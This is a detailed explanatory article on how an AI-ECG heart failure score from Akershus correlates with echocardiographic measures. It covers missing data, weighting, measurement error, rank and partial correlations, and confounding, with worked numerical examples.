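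The patient counts suggest that the later study did not exclude development patients. The earlier paper by Stenhede and colleagues did exclude them, and its test set contained 5,325 people with an ECG within 14 days of an echocardiogram. The later study covers one more month but has a much stricter time limit, so with the same exclusion it should have had fewer patients, yet it had 8,147. This is only an inference, since the two studies may have retrieved echocardiograms differently.

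If development patients are in the cohort, the correlations could be somewhat too high. A person's ECGs often look much alike, so a network that fits its training recordings very closely can give a later ECG from the same person a score close to the earlier label, which is related to heart function. The effect is probably small, because the model distinguished patients with and without heart failure about as well at Akershus as in Boston, where none of the patients had been used to develop it. Repeating the analysis without the development patients would show whether they raised the correlations.

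### Which measures to include

The team chose 15 measures relevant to diagnosing heart failure from those that examiners enter in routine reports. The results cannot directly show whether the score tracks a trait outside this list. The list omits the severity of valve disease, for example, although a leaking or narrowed valve can cause heart failure and other AI-ECG models are built to detect valve disease. If the Akershus score partly tracks valve disease, these correlations would show it only indirectly, through enlarged chambers or raised pressure.

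Several measures also share components. The speed e′ is the denominator of E/e′, and the usual formula for left ventricular mass includes wall thickness. A score's correlations with both members of such a pair are weaker evidence than correlations with two unrelated measures.

How researchers adjust for body size matters too. For the indexed measures, the Akershus team estimated body surface area with the Du Bois formula:

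body surface area (m²) = 0.007184 × weight (kg)^0.425 × height (cm)^0.725

A person 170 cm tall has a body surface area of about 1.81 m² at 70 kg and 2.19 m² at 110 kg. A left atrial volume of 65 ml therefore works out to 36 ml/m² in the lighter person, above the usual limit of 34, but only 30 ml/m² in the heavier one. Obesity is common in HFpEF, so dividing by body surface area can make an enlarged atrium look normal in some of the patients in whom atrial size matters most.

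### Missing measurements

No echocardiographic measure was available for every patient, because examiners record the measures that are relevant to the clinical question and that the images allow. As a result, some correlations are based on almost three times as many patients as others.

| Measure | Patients with a value | Share of 8,147 |
|---|---|---|
| TAPSE | 7,248 | 89% |
| e′ | 7,203 | 88% |
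| A | 6,853 | 84% |
| E/A | 6,846 | 84% |
| LVEF | 6,518 | 80% |
| PASP | 5,273 | 65% |
| Left ventricular end-diastolic volume index | 5,179 | 64% |
| Cardiac index | 5,175 | 64% |
| Left atrial volume index | 4,936 | 61% |
| Left ventricular mass index | 4,863 | 60% |
| E/e′ | 4,426 | 54% |
| MAPSE | 4,177 | 51% |
| GLS | 2,899 | 36% |
| Septal thickness | 2,530 | 31% |
| Posterior wall thickness | 2,500 | 31% |

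GLS has the strongest correlation with the score but is available for only about a third of the cohort, while TAPSE has a weaker correlation and is available for nearly everyone. A ranking of the 15 measures therefore compares correlations from different, partly overlapping groups of patients. GLS could rank first because it is the measure most closely related to the score, or because the score correlates more strongly with most measures in the patients who have GLS measurements.

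Some of the gaps come from reporting habits. Calculating E/A requires E, so at least 5,902 patients must have had both E and e′, yet E/e′ is available for only 4,426. The team evidently used E/e′ only where the report contained it, and could have calculated it for almost 1,500 more patients.

Other gaps depend on the patient's health. Of the 2,293 patients with a heart failure diagnosis at any time, 2,007 (88%) had a recorded LVEF, compared with 77% of the other 5,854 patients. Evidently, either examiners recorded LVEF more often in patients with heart failure, or doctors diagnosed heart failure more readily when they had an LVEF. Either way, the patients with a recorded LVEF are sicker on average than those without one.

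When examiners measure strain in only some patients, the effect on its correlation with the AI score is hard to predict. If they measured it mainly when the images were clear, the values would be unusually accurate and the correlation would be higher than in the whole cohort. The correlation would be lower if they measured strain mainly in patients with borderline LVEF, because those patients would resemble one another more.

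### Weighting the patients who have a measurement

Stenhede and colleagues checked the GLS result with inverse-probability weighting. In this method, researchers use recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of having the measurement, then weight each measured patient by one divided by that probability. Measured patients therefore count more when similar patients usually lack the measurement.

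Suppose a cohort contains 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, and examiners measured strain in 500 of the younger and 200 of the older. The probabilities of being measured are 0.5 and 0.2, so the weights are 2 and 5. The 500 younger patients then count as 1,000, and so do the 200 older ones, which restores the age balance of the full cohort.

The Akershus team estimated the probabilities from age, sex and earlier diagnoses. They used stabilised weights, which researchers usually obtain by multiplying each weight by the overall share of patients with a measurement. In the example this share is 0.35, so the weights become 0.7 and 1.75. The team also capped the weights at the 99th percentile so a few unusual patients could not dominate the result. The weighted correlation between GLS and the score was similar to the unweighted correlation of 0.57.

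That result makes it unlikely that differences in age, sex or recorded illness produced the GLS correlation. But weighting by recorded illnesses changes little if those illnesses barely affected who had a strain measurement, which may be the case here. The article's subgroup counts imply that GLS was available for 38% of patients with an earlier heart failure diagnosis and 35% of those without one.

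The method also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with and without a measurement are otherwise alike. Image quality is likely to break this assumption. Among 100 patients of the same age and sex with the same diagnoses, examiners might measure strain in 40 of the 50 with clear images but only 10 of the 50 with poor ones. The records do not include image quality, so all 100 patients get the same estimated probability of being measured, 0.5, and every measured patient gets a weight of 2. The weighted group then represents 80 patients with clear images and 20 with poor ones, instead of 50 of each.

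Image quality may well be related to the heart as well as to the measurement. Ultrasound images are often worse in people with obesity or lung disease. The weighting accounted for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but not body weight, so patients with obesity-related HFpEF may be under-represented in the GLS result even after weighting. Stenhede and colleagues consider the missing values for several important measures unlikely to be random.

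The GLS and LVEF correlations are also not directly comparable after weighting, because weighting makes the GLS group resemble the whole cohort, while the LVEF correlation still comes from its own unweighted group. Calculating both correlations in the patients who have both measurements would test the ranking more directly.

Researchers could also measure strain again from the stored images. *External validation of a deep learning algorithm for automated echocardiographic strain measurements* describes software that analysed 89% of the echocardiograms in a Taiwanese hospital cohort. Its GLS values differed from manual ones by 2.0 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.84 with them. At a similar success rate, the software would more than double the number of Akershus patients with a GLS value. The patients without one would probably still be those with the poorest images.

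### How measurement error changes the ranking

Even with complete data, a measure that examiners can record precisely has an advantage over one that they cannot. Suppose that each recorded value is the true value plus a random error. The reliability of the measure is the share of the variation between recorded values that comes from real differences between patients:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

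A reliability of 1 means no random error. If the errors in the score and in the measure are unrelated, they add to the spread of both quantities but not to the tendency of the two to rise together. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of score × reliability of measure)

Suppose the score has a reliability of 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.65 with each of two measures. If the first measure has a reliability of 0.85, its observed correlation with the score is 0.65 × √(0.95 × 0.85) = 0.58. If the second has a reliability of 0.70, its observed correlation is 0.53. The first ranks higher even though the true correlations are equal. The formula is exact for ordinary linear correlations but only approximate for the rank correlations used at Akershus.

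A reliability of 0.95 for the score may be optimistic. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* tested a commercial AI-ECG model that sorts people into four classes of risk for atrial fibrillation. Agreement between repeated recordings was 0.72 within 4 minutes and 0.47 over 15 minutes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Moving the chest electrodes up or down made large disagreements more common. The Akershus model predicts a different condition and gives a continuous score, so these figures do not apply to it directly. An unreliable score would lower all 15 correlations by roughly the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

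The reliability of the ultrasound measures affects the order, and the published figures for GLS and LVEF conflict. Karlsen, Dahlslett and colleagues (2019), in *Global longitudinal strain is a more reproducible measure of left ventricular function*, had an expert and a trainee each scan the same 47 patients and analyse their own images. The intraclass correlation, an estimate of reliability, was 0.89 for GLS and 0.63 for LVEF. Baron, Berglund and colleagues (2018), in *Test–retest reliability of new and conventional echocardiographic parameters*, found almost no difference in reliability. Two experienced examiners scanned each of 30 patients, two readers analysed every scan, and the reliability was 0.985 for GLS, 0.979 for LVEF and 0.980 for MAPSE.

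The choice between these figures matters for the Akershus result, where the observed correlations were 0.57 for GLS and, ignoring the sign, 0.45 for LVEF. Dividing each by the square-root term in the formula estimates the true correlation. If the score's reliability is 0.95, the figures from Karlsen and colleagues give 0.62 for GLS and 0.58 for LVEF, so measurement error would account for about two thirds of the observed gap between GLS and LVEF. The figures from Baron and colleagues give 0.59 and 0.47, so measurement error would account for almost none of it.

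Much of the disagreement probably comes from how varied each study's patients were. Reliability depends on how much patients differ as well as on the size of the errors, so the same error lowers reliability more when patients' hearts are similar. The standard deviation of LVEF was 8 to 9 percentage points in Karlsen and colleagues' patients and 16 points in Baron and colleagues' patients, whose LVEF ranged from 14 to 73%.

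As a rough check, *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies, reports that 95% of the differences between two measurements should fall between −13.4 and +12.7 percentage points for LVEF and between −4.3 and +2.3 for GLS. If both measurements are equally noisy, each has a typical error of about 4.7 points for LVEF and 1.2 for GLS. With errors of this size, reliability is about 0.69 for LVEF and 0.87 for GLS among patients who vary as little as those of Karlsen and colleagues, and 0.92 and 0.94 among patients who vary as much as those of Baron and colleagues.

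The Akershus cohort probably lies between the two. It includes 1,129 patients with heart failure and an LVEF below 50%, but most of the 4,511 patients with a recorded LVEF and no heart failure diagnosis presumably had a normal LVEF. Conditions were also less favourable than in the study by Baron and colleagues, which included only patients with a regular rhythm and adequate images. Measurement error therefore probably explains part of GLS's advantage over LVEF, but these figures are too uncertain to estimate how much.

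Random error is less likely to explain why E/e′ ranked lower, with a correlation of 0.36 with the score. When the trainee in the study by Karlsen and colleagues analysed both sets of images, the reliability of E/e′ was 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 for GLS. But E/e′ can be repeatable and still be a poor estimate of the pressure in the heart. If it is wrong for a particular patient, it will probably be wrong in the same way on a second scan. The score could therefore follow the actual pressure more closely than its correlation with E/e′ suggests.

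## Calculating the correlations and reading them together

For each of the 15 ultrasound measures, Stenhede and colleagues ranked the patients who had a recorded value, once by that measure and once by AI-ECG score, and calculated how well the two rankings agree. The result is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1.

### Spearman's ρ

Suppose five patients have a GLS of −21, −19, −17, −14 and −10%, and scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.60 and 0.85. Their strain ranks, from the strongest contraction to the weakest, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their score ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. If no two patients share a value, the formula is

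ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of patients, *d* is the difference between a patient's two ranks, and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. In the example only the second and third patients have different ranks on the two lists, each by one place, so the squares add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

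Patients often share a value, particularly for LVEF, which examiners tend to round. Researchers give tied patients the average of the ranks they occupy, then calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this gives the same answer as the formula above.

An ordinary correlation of the raw values measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Akershus team expected the score to rise or fall consistently with most measures, but not in a straight line, and a rank correlation requires only a consistent direction. Ranks also suit a score that is not a calibrated probability, because any rescaling that keeps the patients in the same order leaves ρ unchanged. But ranks discard the size of differences. In the example, the step from 0.05 to 0.08 counts as much as the step from 0.12 to 0.60. In a cohort with many low scores, small differences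 among fairly healthy patients can therefore strongly influence ρ.

### Confidence intervals

The team used the bootstrap to estimate how much each correlation might vary by chance. For GLS, a program draws 2,899 patients at random from the 2,899 in the data, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% do not appear. The program calculates ρ in this sample and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give the 95% confidence interval, which for GLS runs from 0.54 to 0.59.

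The researchers also ran a permutation test. A program shuffles the scores among the patients, which breaks any link with the ultrasound measure, and counts how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. With 5,175 patients, even a very weak correlation, with a ρ of about 0.03 in either direction, is significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation with cardiac index, −0.06, is therefore significant, although cardiac index accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in score ranks.

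Neither method corrects for selective referral or missing strain measurements. A larger sample with the same selection would give a narrower interval around the same biased value.

### The Akershus correlations

| Measure | What it describes | Patients | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLS | Pumping | 2,899 | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| MAPSE | Pumping | 4,177 | −0.49 | −0.51 to −0.47 |
| LVEF | Pumping | 6,518 | −0.45 | −0.47 to −0.43 |
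| Left atrial volume index | Filling | 4,936 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| PASP | Filling | 5,273 | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| Left ventricular mass index | Structure | 4,863 | 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| E/e′ | Filling | 4,426 | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| e′ | Filling | 7,203 | −0.35 | −0.37 to −0.33 |
| TAPSE | Pumping (right ventricle) | 7,248 | −0.34 | −0.36 to −0.32 |
| Septal thickness | Structure | 2,530 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
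| Posterior wall thickness | Structure | 2,500 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Left ventricular end-diastolic volume index | Structure | 5,179 | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Cardiac index | Pumping | 5,175 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| A | Filling | 6,853 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| E/A | Filling | 6,846 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.02 |

The first eleven correlations all have the sign that disease would produce. The score rises as strain moves towards zero, the atrium enlarges and pulmonary pressure increases, and it falls as MAPSE, LVEF, e′ and TAPSE increase.

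A ρ of 0.57 is substantial, but its square is 0.32, so strain accounts for only about a third of the variation in score ranks. If strain and score followed a joint bell-shaped distribution, then in a random pair of patients, the one with weaker strain would have the higher score about 70% of the time for a ρ of 0.57, 65% for 0.45 and 57% for 0.22, compared with 50% if strain and score were unrelated.

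Stenhede and colleagues conclude that the score aligns primarily with systolic function, meaning how well the heart contracts. The evidence is mainly the score's correlations with GLS and MAPSE. LVEF ranks third, but its correlation is only slightly stronger than that of left atrial volume, and the two intervals overlap when the sign is ignored. GLS and MAPSE also describe nearly the same movement, so the second result partly repeats the first. The data better support the narrower claim that the score follows lengthwise shortening more closely than it follows ejection fraction or any single measure of filling.

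The four main filling measures have similar correlations, between 0.35 and 0.43 in absolute value, but the measures are not independent of one another. Several of them rise with left atrial pressure, so a score related only to that pressure would correlate with all of those.

Much of the table could even come from differences in overall severity alone. Suppose the score correlates at 0.7 with the general severity of heart disease, and each ultrasound measure correlates at 0.6 with that same severity. If nothing else connects them, the score will correlate at about 0.42 with every measure. Most of the stronger Akershus correlations are close to that. Separate correlations cannot show whether the network detects weak contraction, high pressure and heavy muscle individually or detects only general severity.

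### Where the score starts to rise

A single ρ does not show where along a measure the score changes, so the team also drew a curve of the median score across each measure. To find the curve's height at a GLS of −16%, a program weights every patient by how close their strain is to −16%. A common weighting is

weight = exp(−(*x* − *x*₀)² ÷ 2*h*²)

where *x* is the patient's value, *x*₀ is the point on the curve and *h*, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weights fall off. With a bandwidth of one percentage point, a patient at −16% gets a weight of 1, one at −17% gets 0.61, one at −18% gets 0.14 and one at −20% counts for practically nothing. The program then finds the score with half of the total weight below it. Repeating this along the whole range of strain gives the curve, and this is called kernel smoothing. A wide bandwidth blurs sharp bends, while a narrow one produces wiggles that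 reflect only a few patients. The curve is least reliable at the ends, where patients are scarce.

At Akershus, scores were consistently low in patients with a GLS stronger than about −18% and rose once GLS was weaker than about −16%. Scores were low when LVEF was above 55% and consistently high when it was 40% or below. They rose progressively with PASP from about 30 mmHg. These thresholds are close to the limits that cardiologists use, although the network was trained without ultrasound measurements.

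The sharpness of the rise is less informative than its position. The training rules kept clear cases and clearly healthy patients and removed most of those in between, which tends to push a network's scores toward 0 or 1. When scores cluster at both ends, a small change in the mix of patients can make the median jump. Suppose every score is either 0.1 or 0.9. If 45% of patients have the high score, the median is 0.1. If 55% have it, the median is 0.9, although the mean has risen only from 0.46 to 0.54. The shaded band around each curve contains the middle half of the scores, so it shows how much patients differ, not how uncertain the curve is. It becomes very wide where high and low scores are mixed, which helps to identify these jumps.

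The flat part of the curve also brings ρ closer to zero. The score hardly changes above an LVEF of 55%, so the order of patients in that range is mostly noise, and many hospital patients have a normal LVEF. A measure can therefore have a modest ρ in the whole cohort and still separate very weak hearts from healthy ones.

### Measures with a correlation near zero

The correlation between the score and E/A is 0.00, which might suggest that the score has nothing to do with this ratio. But ρ detects only relations that keep one direction. Stenhede and colleagues found that the score often rose at both extremes of the measures with the weakest correlations. Five invented patients show how such a pattern can produce a correlation of exactly zero:

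| E/A | Score | Rank by E/A | Rank by score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120 ÷ 120 = 0. Yet the patients with the lowest and highest E/A have by far the highest scores.

This shape is plausible for E/A because the ratio falls in early diastolic disease and rises again as the disease advances. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Diastolic Dynamics and Evaluation through Echocardiography*, describe a stage in between, which doctors call pseudonormal, when early inflow speed looks normal again. *Preoperative Right Ventricular Tei Index as a High-Risk Marker for Adverse Outcomes* gives typical E/A limits for the three grades of diastolic dysfunction, which are below 0.8 in the first,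 between 0.8 and 1.5 in the second, and 2 or more in the third.

Teaching slides from the Cleveland Clinic on the 2025 American criteria list both a low E/A (0.8 or lower) and a high one (2 or higher) among the markers of diastolic dysfunction. In the guideline itself, *Recommendations for the Evaluation of Left Ventricular Diastolic Function by Echocardiography*, Nagueh, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) warn that a normal inflow pattern can be hard to tell from a pseudonormal one, particularly when LVEF is normal. By contrast, e′ is low in every grade of diastolic dysfunction, which probably explains why it has a correlation of −0.35 with the score while E/A has none.

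Deaths can follow a similar curve. *Incremental prognostic value of echocardiography of left ventricular remodeling and diastolic function* (Kim, She and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,511 patients with coronary disease and a low LVEF. Mortality was lowest at an E/A of about 0.8. Patients with a ratio above 1.0 died at 1.58 times the rate of those between 0.6 and 1.0. Patients below 0.6 died at 1.16 times that rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 1.53, so the increase at low ratios may be due to chance.

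In these weak hearts, a higher E/A also went with a higher estimated filling pressure. The average E/e′ was 12.3 in patients with an E/A of 0.6 or lower, 17.0 in the middle group and 26.9 in those above 2.3. If the same holds at Akershus, the score should rise with E/A among patients with a weak ventricle, while a low ratio may be the more common warning sign in the others. The correlations differ slightly in this way, at 0.14 for an LVEF of 40% or lower and −0.06 for 50% or higher. The correlation of zero for the whole cohort may therefore arise both because the relation is curved and because it runs in opposite directions in different groups.

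Atrial fibrillation also affects the result because the atrium does not contract in a coordinated way, so there is no A wave and no E/A ratio. Patients who were in this rhythm during the echocardiogram are therefore missing from the correlations with A and E/A but remain in those with LVEF and left atrial volume. At Akershus, patients with atrial fibrillation on their ECG generally had higher scores, so the correlations with A and E/A leave out many high-scoring patients.

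Researchers who suspect a U-shaped relation can instead correlate the score with the distance from a normal value. In the five-patient example, the distances from an E/A of 1.0 are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and their ρ with the score is 0.70. Researchers should choose the normal value beforehand, preferably by age, because trying many values and keeping the one with the strongest correlation would exaggerate the relation. They can avoid choosing a normal value by fitting a flexible curve and testing it in other patients.

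A correlation near zero can also mean that the score and the measure are unrelated. Kim and colleagues found almost the same cardiac index in their three E/A groups, between 2.35 and 2.42 litres per minute per square metre, although the group with the highest ratio had a lower LVEF and larger ventricles. Patients in that group also had faster heartbeats, which help maintain output at rest. Resting cardiac index may therefore be a poor indicator of how sick a patient's heart is, in which case a heart failure score would not be expected to track it closely. By contrast, the score could correlate weakly with the volume of the full ventricle even if the two are related. Heart failure can occur with either a dilated chamber or a small, thick-walled one, and combining patients of both types would weaken any correlation between volume and a score that detects both.

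### Whether strain adds anything to ejection fraction

GLS and LVEF describe the same contraction, so the score's correlation with one could follow from its correlation with the other. A partial correlation tests this by asking whether, among patients with the same LVEF, those with weaker strain still have higher scores. Writing *s* for the score, *g* for GLS and *l* for LVEF, the partial correlation between score and GLS is

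ρ(*s*,*g* given *l*) = (ρ*sg* − ρ*sl* × ρ*gl*) ÷ √((1 − ρ*sl*²)(1 − ρ*gl*²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation between score and strain that would arise through LVEF alone. Two of the three values needed are in the table of results. The third, the correlation between GLS and LVEF at Akershus, belongs to the full correlation matrix in the article's supplement. A value of −0.7 serves here as an illustration. The correlation that would arise through LVEF alone is then −0.45 × −0.7 = 0.315, and the partial correlation is

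(0.57 − 0.315) ÷ √(0.7975 × 0.51) = 0.40

Swapping GLS and LVEF in the formula gives a correlation of −0.09 between LVEF and the score among patients with the same strain. On these assumptions, LVEF adds very little information about the score once strain is known, while strain adds a good deal beyond LVEF.

The assumed value is realistic, but published correlations vary widely between patient groups. *Prognostic value of temporal patterns of global longitudinal strain* reports −0.68 in patients with chronic heart failure. *Effects of acromegaly treatment on left ventricular systolic function* reports −0.54 in people with acromegaly, a disease of excess growth hormone. *Global longitudinal strain manually measured from mid-myocardial lengths is a reliable alternative* reports an absolute correlation of 0.885 across 154 echocardiograms. Putting the weakest and strongest of these correlations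 into the formula shows how much the assumption matters.

| Assumed correlation between GLS and LVEF | Score and GLS, given LVEF | Score and LVEF, given GLS |
|---|---|---|
| −0.54 | 0.44 | −0.21 |
| −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| −0.885 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The GLS result barely changes, but the LVEF result changes sign. A positive value would mean that, among patients with equal strain, those with a higher LVEF have slightly higher scores. This could happen in small, thick-walled hearts, but it could also be an artefact of combining correlations from different patients.

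The formula assumes that all three correlations describe the same people, but the 0.57 comes from 2,899 patients and the −0.45 from 6,518. This problem is more serious than the choice of −0.7. If the score's correlation with LVEF were −0.55 among the patients who have a strain measurement, the partial correlations would be 0.31 for GLS and −0.26 for LVEF. Strain would still have the stronger partial correlation, but LVEF would no longer look redundant. Noisy LVEF readings would also exaggerate the contribution of strain, because adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of the effect of true LVEF.

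A fair comparison would start with the patients who have both measurements and calculate all three correlations in them. The researchers would then need to test whether the score's correlations with GLS and LVEF differ in strength. These two correlations are dependent because they use the same scores from the same patients. A chance excess of very sick patients, for example, would tend to strengthen both. One solution is to bootstrap the difference by resampling the patients 10,000 times and subtracting one correlation's absolute value from the other's each time. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

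For 2,899 patients with correlations of 0.57, −0.45 and −0.7, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 0.02, compared with 0.04 if the correlations were independent. A gap of 0.12 would be well above both margins, so the main uncertainty is whether the gap is still 0.12 in patients who have both measurements. The same procedure would help with closer comparisons, such as LVEF against left atrial volume, where the published gap is only 0.02.

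### Strain in hypertensive patients with a normal ejection fraction

Another way to separate strain from LVEF is to study only patients whose LVEF is normal. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography for identifying subclinical left ventricular dysfunction in hypertensive individuals* (Bayraktar, 2026) studied 348 adults with high blood pressure and an LVEF of at least 50% at a centre in Türkiye. The study excluded people with coronary disease, persistent atrial fibrillation, bundle branch block (a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex) or poor images. Bayraktar used a convolutional network, without retraining it, that its developers had trained on paired ECGs and echocardiograms to detect a weak left ventricle.

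The study defined abnormal strain as a GLS closer to zero than −18%, and 134 patients (38.5%) met the definition. Their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.29 in the others, and the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.86. At a cut-off of 0.47, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 78%. Average LVEF was almost the same in both groups (58.7% with abnormal strain and 59.8% without), so differences in LVEF can hardly explain the result.

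Bayraktar reports a correlation of −0.63 between GLS and the score, while the Akershus correlation is positive, but the two results describe the same relationship. Average GLS was −15.8% in the abnormal group and −19.6% in the normal one, so the group with the higher scores also had the higher (less negative) signed strain. Given the reported standard deviations, this difference alone would produce a Pearson correlation of about +0.54, and no pattern within the groups could bring the total below about +0.12. The reported sign is therefore possible only if the calculation used strain without its minus sign, as 15.8 and 19.6. The article's table supports this, because it labels the strain row "absolute" but still prints the minus signs. With signed values, the correlation would be +0.63.

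Another reported figure, a change in strain of 1.18 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in the score, does not fit the rest. Given the published averages and standard deviations, the slope of a simple regression cannot exceed about 0.9 points per 0.1 rise. The figure may instead come from the group averages, because dividing the difference in average strain by the difference in average score gives 1.19. The reported AUC is more consistent with the published averages and standard deviations, which imply a value of about 0.88.

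Bayraktar also adjusted for left ventricular mass, E/e′, age and duration of hypertension. After this adjustment, each 0.1 rise in the score multiplied the odds of abnormal strain by 1.12, which Bayraktar presents as evidence that the model does not merely reflect remodelling or impaired filling. But the unadjusted factor, estimated from the group averages, is roughly 2.5. If both figures are right, the adjustment removed most of the association, which suggests that the score and strain are related largely because both worsen in older patients with heavier, stiffer hearts.

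Even so, a correlation of 0.63 is surprisingly high for people with a normal LVEF. At Akershus, the correlation between GLS and the score was 0.37 among patients with an LVEF of 50% or higher. The approximate interval for the hypertension study, 0.56 to 0.69, is well above that, so chance alone does not explain the difference. Good images and a single brand of ultrasound software probably made the strain values more precise. The models also differ, since the one in the hypertension study was trained using echocardiograms.

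Blood pressure also complicates the interpretation. Systolic pressure averaged 142 mmHg in the patients with abnormal strain and 131 mmHg in the others. Nagueh and colleagues point out that GLS depends on the load on the heart, so a ventricle pumping against higher pressure may shorten less even if its muscle is equally strong. The patients with abnormal strain were also seven years older on average, and age itself changes both the electrocardiogram and the heart.

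## Checking confounders, subgroups and other hospitals

Older patients tend to have weaker heart muscle and more abnormal ECGs, so a network that only estimated age from the waveform would still give scores that correlate with strain. Stenhede and colleagues checked whether such confounding explained their main result, the correlation of 0.57 between GLS and the score, by adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses and by excluding certain patients.

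### Partial rank correlation

*Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026), a genetics paper, gives the three steps for calculating a partial rank correlation. Researchers first rank the patients on each of the two quantities. They then use linear regression to predict each patient's ranks from age or other variables, and subtract each prediction from the actual rank to get a residual. Finally, they calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

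Suppose three younger and three older patients are ranked by strain, from the strongest contraction to the weakest. Age group is the only variable to remove, so each patient's predicted rank is the average rank of their age group, which is 2 for the younger patients and 5 for the older ones.

| Patient | Score rank | Strain rank | Score residual | Strain residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
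| Younger, B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Younger, C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Older, D | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Older, E | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Older, F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The original ranks have a correlation of 0.89. For the residuals, the products of the two columns add up to 2 and the squares in each column add up to 4, so the correlation is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Much of the original correlation arose because the older patients had both higher scores and weaker strain.

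At Akershus the adjustment made much less difference:

| Analysis of GLS and the score | Patients | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2,899 | 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| Adjusted for age and sex | 2,899 | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Adjusted for age, sex and six illnesses | 2,899 | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Only patients without selected ECG abnormalities | 2,337 | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
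| Only patients without known heart failure | 2,617 | 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

The six illnesses were atrial fibrillation, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, hypertension, ischaemic heart disease (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) and previous heart attack. GLS also had the strongest partial correlation of all 15 measures after both adjustments.

A moderate influence of age would produce a drop of about this size, from 0.57 to 0.51. If age correlated at 0.45 with the score and 0.30 with GLS, the partial correlation formula used earlier for LVEF would give (0.57 − 0.135) ÷ √(0.7975 × 0.91) = 0.51.

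The model's accuracy within age groups also suggests that the score is more than an estimate of age. In their earlier paper, Stenhede and colleagues report an AUC for a heart failure code within 60 days of 0.88 in patients under 55, 0.85 between 55 and 74, and 0.80 in the oldest group. A score that followed only age would have an AUC close to 0.5 in a group where age varied little. These groups are wide, so age could still help somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for an AUC of 0.80 or more.

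### What the adjustment can leave behind

The adjustment removes only the part of the age effect that the regression can fit. The Akershus team ranked the score and the ultrasound measures but did not report ranking age. If they modelled age in years with a linear effect, and scores rose steeply only after 75, some of the age effect would remain in the residuals.

The form of the adjustment can matter a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a partial correlation of −0.03 after adjusting for a variable's raw values and −0.14 after adjusting for its ranks. The researchers caution that ranking can also leave some confounding behind if the confounder adds a fixed amount to the raw values.

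Ranking everyone together before removing age creates a further problem. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the heights of fathers and daughters in two countries. Within each country the rank correlation is 0.58. If a famine has made the fathers in one country 12 cm shorter, a regression on overall ranks that includes country gives a slope of 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation. The Akershus method correlates two sets of residuals, so its result cannot exceed 1, and in this example it would be close to the correct 0.58. But a residual from an overall rank is still not the patient's rank among people of the same age.

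Chernozhukov and colleagues propose ranking each person among others with the same characteristics and correlating those ranks. *Probability-Scale Residuals in HIV/AIDS Research* (Shepherd, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a closely related quantity, the probability that a comparable person has a lower value minus the probability that they have a higher one. A 78-year-old woman whose strain is weaker than that of 70% of women her age would get 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Correlating these values for strain and score would show directly whether patients with weak strain for their age also have high scores for their age. The correlation at Akershus changed so little that the result there would probably be similar.

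### Which variables to adjust for

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on how it is related to the heart and the ECG. A *confounder* influences both quantities under study and can make them correlate even if nothing else links them. Age is the clearest example here, since it changes the heart's conducting tissue and muscle even in people without heart disease. A *mediator* is a step on the path from cause to effect, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

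Atrial fibrillation can be a mediator. A stiff ventricle raises the pressure in the left atrium, the atrium enlarges and begins to fibrillate, and the P waves disappear from the ECG. A network that uses the missing P waves as a sign of high filling pressure is detecting a real consequence of the disease. Adjusting for atrial fibrillation would remove that part of the correlation.

A previous heart attack raises a similar problem because it leaves a scar that weakens strain and changes the QRS complex. Like age, the scar is a common cause of both findings, but it is also something a heart failure model ought to detect. Adjusting the correlation for previous infarction can show whether the score follows strain for other reasons, while the unadjusted correlation better describes how the score behaves in patients.

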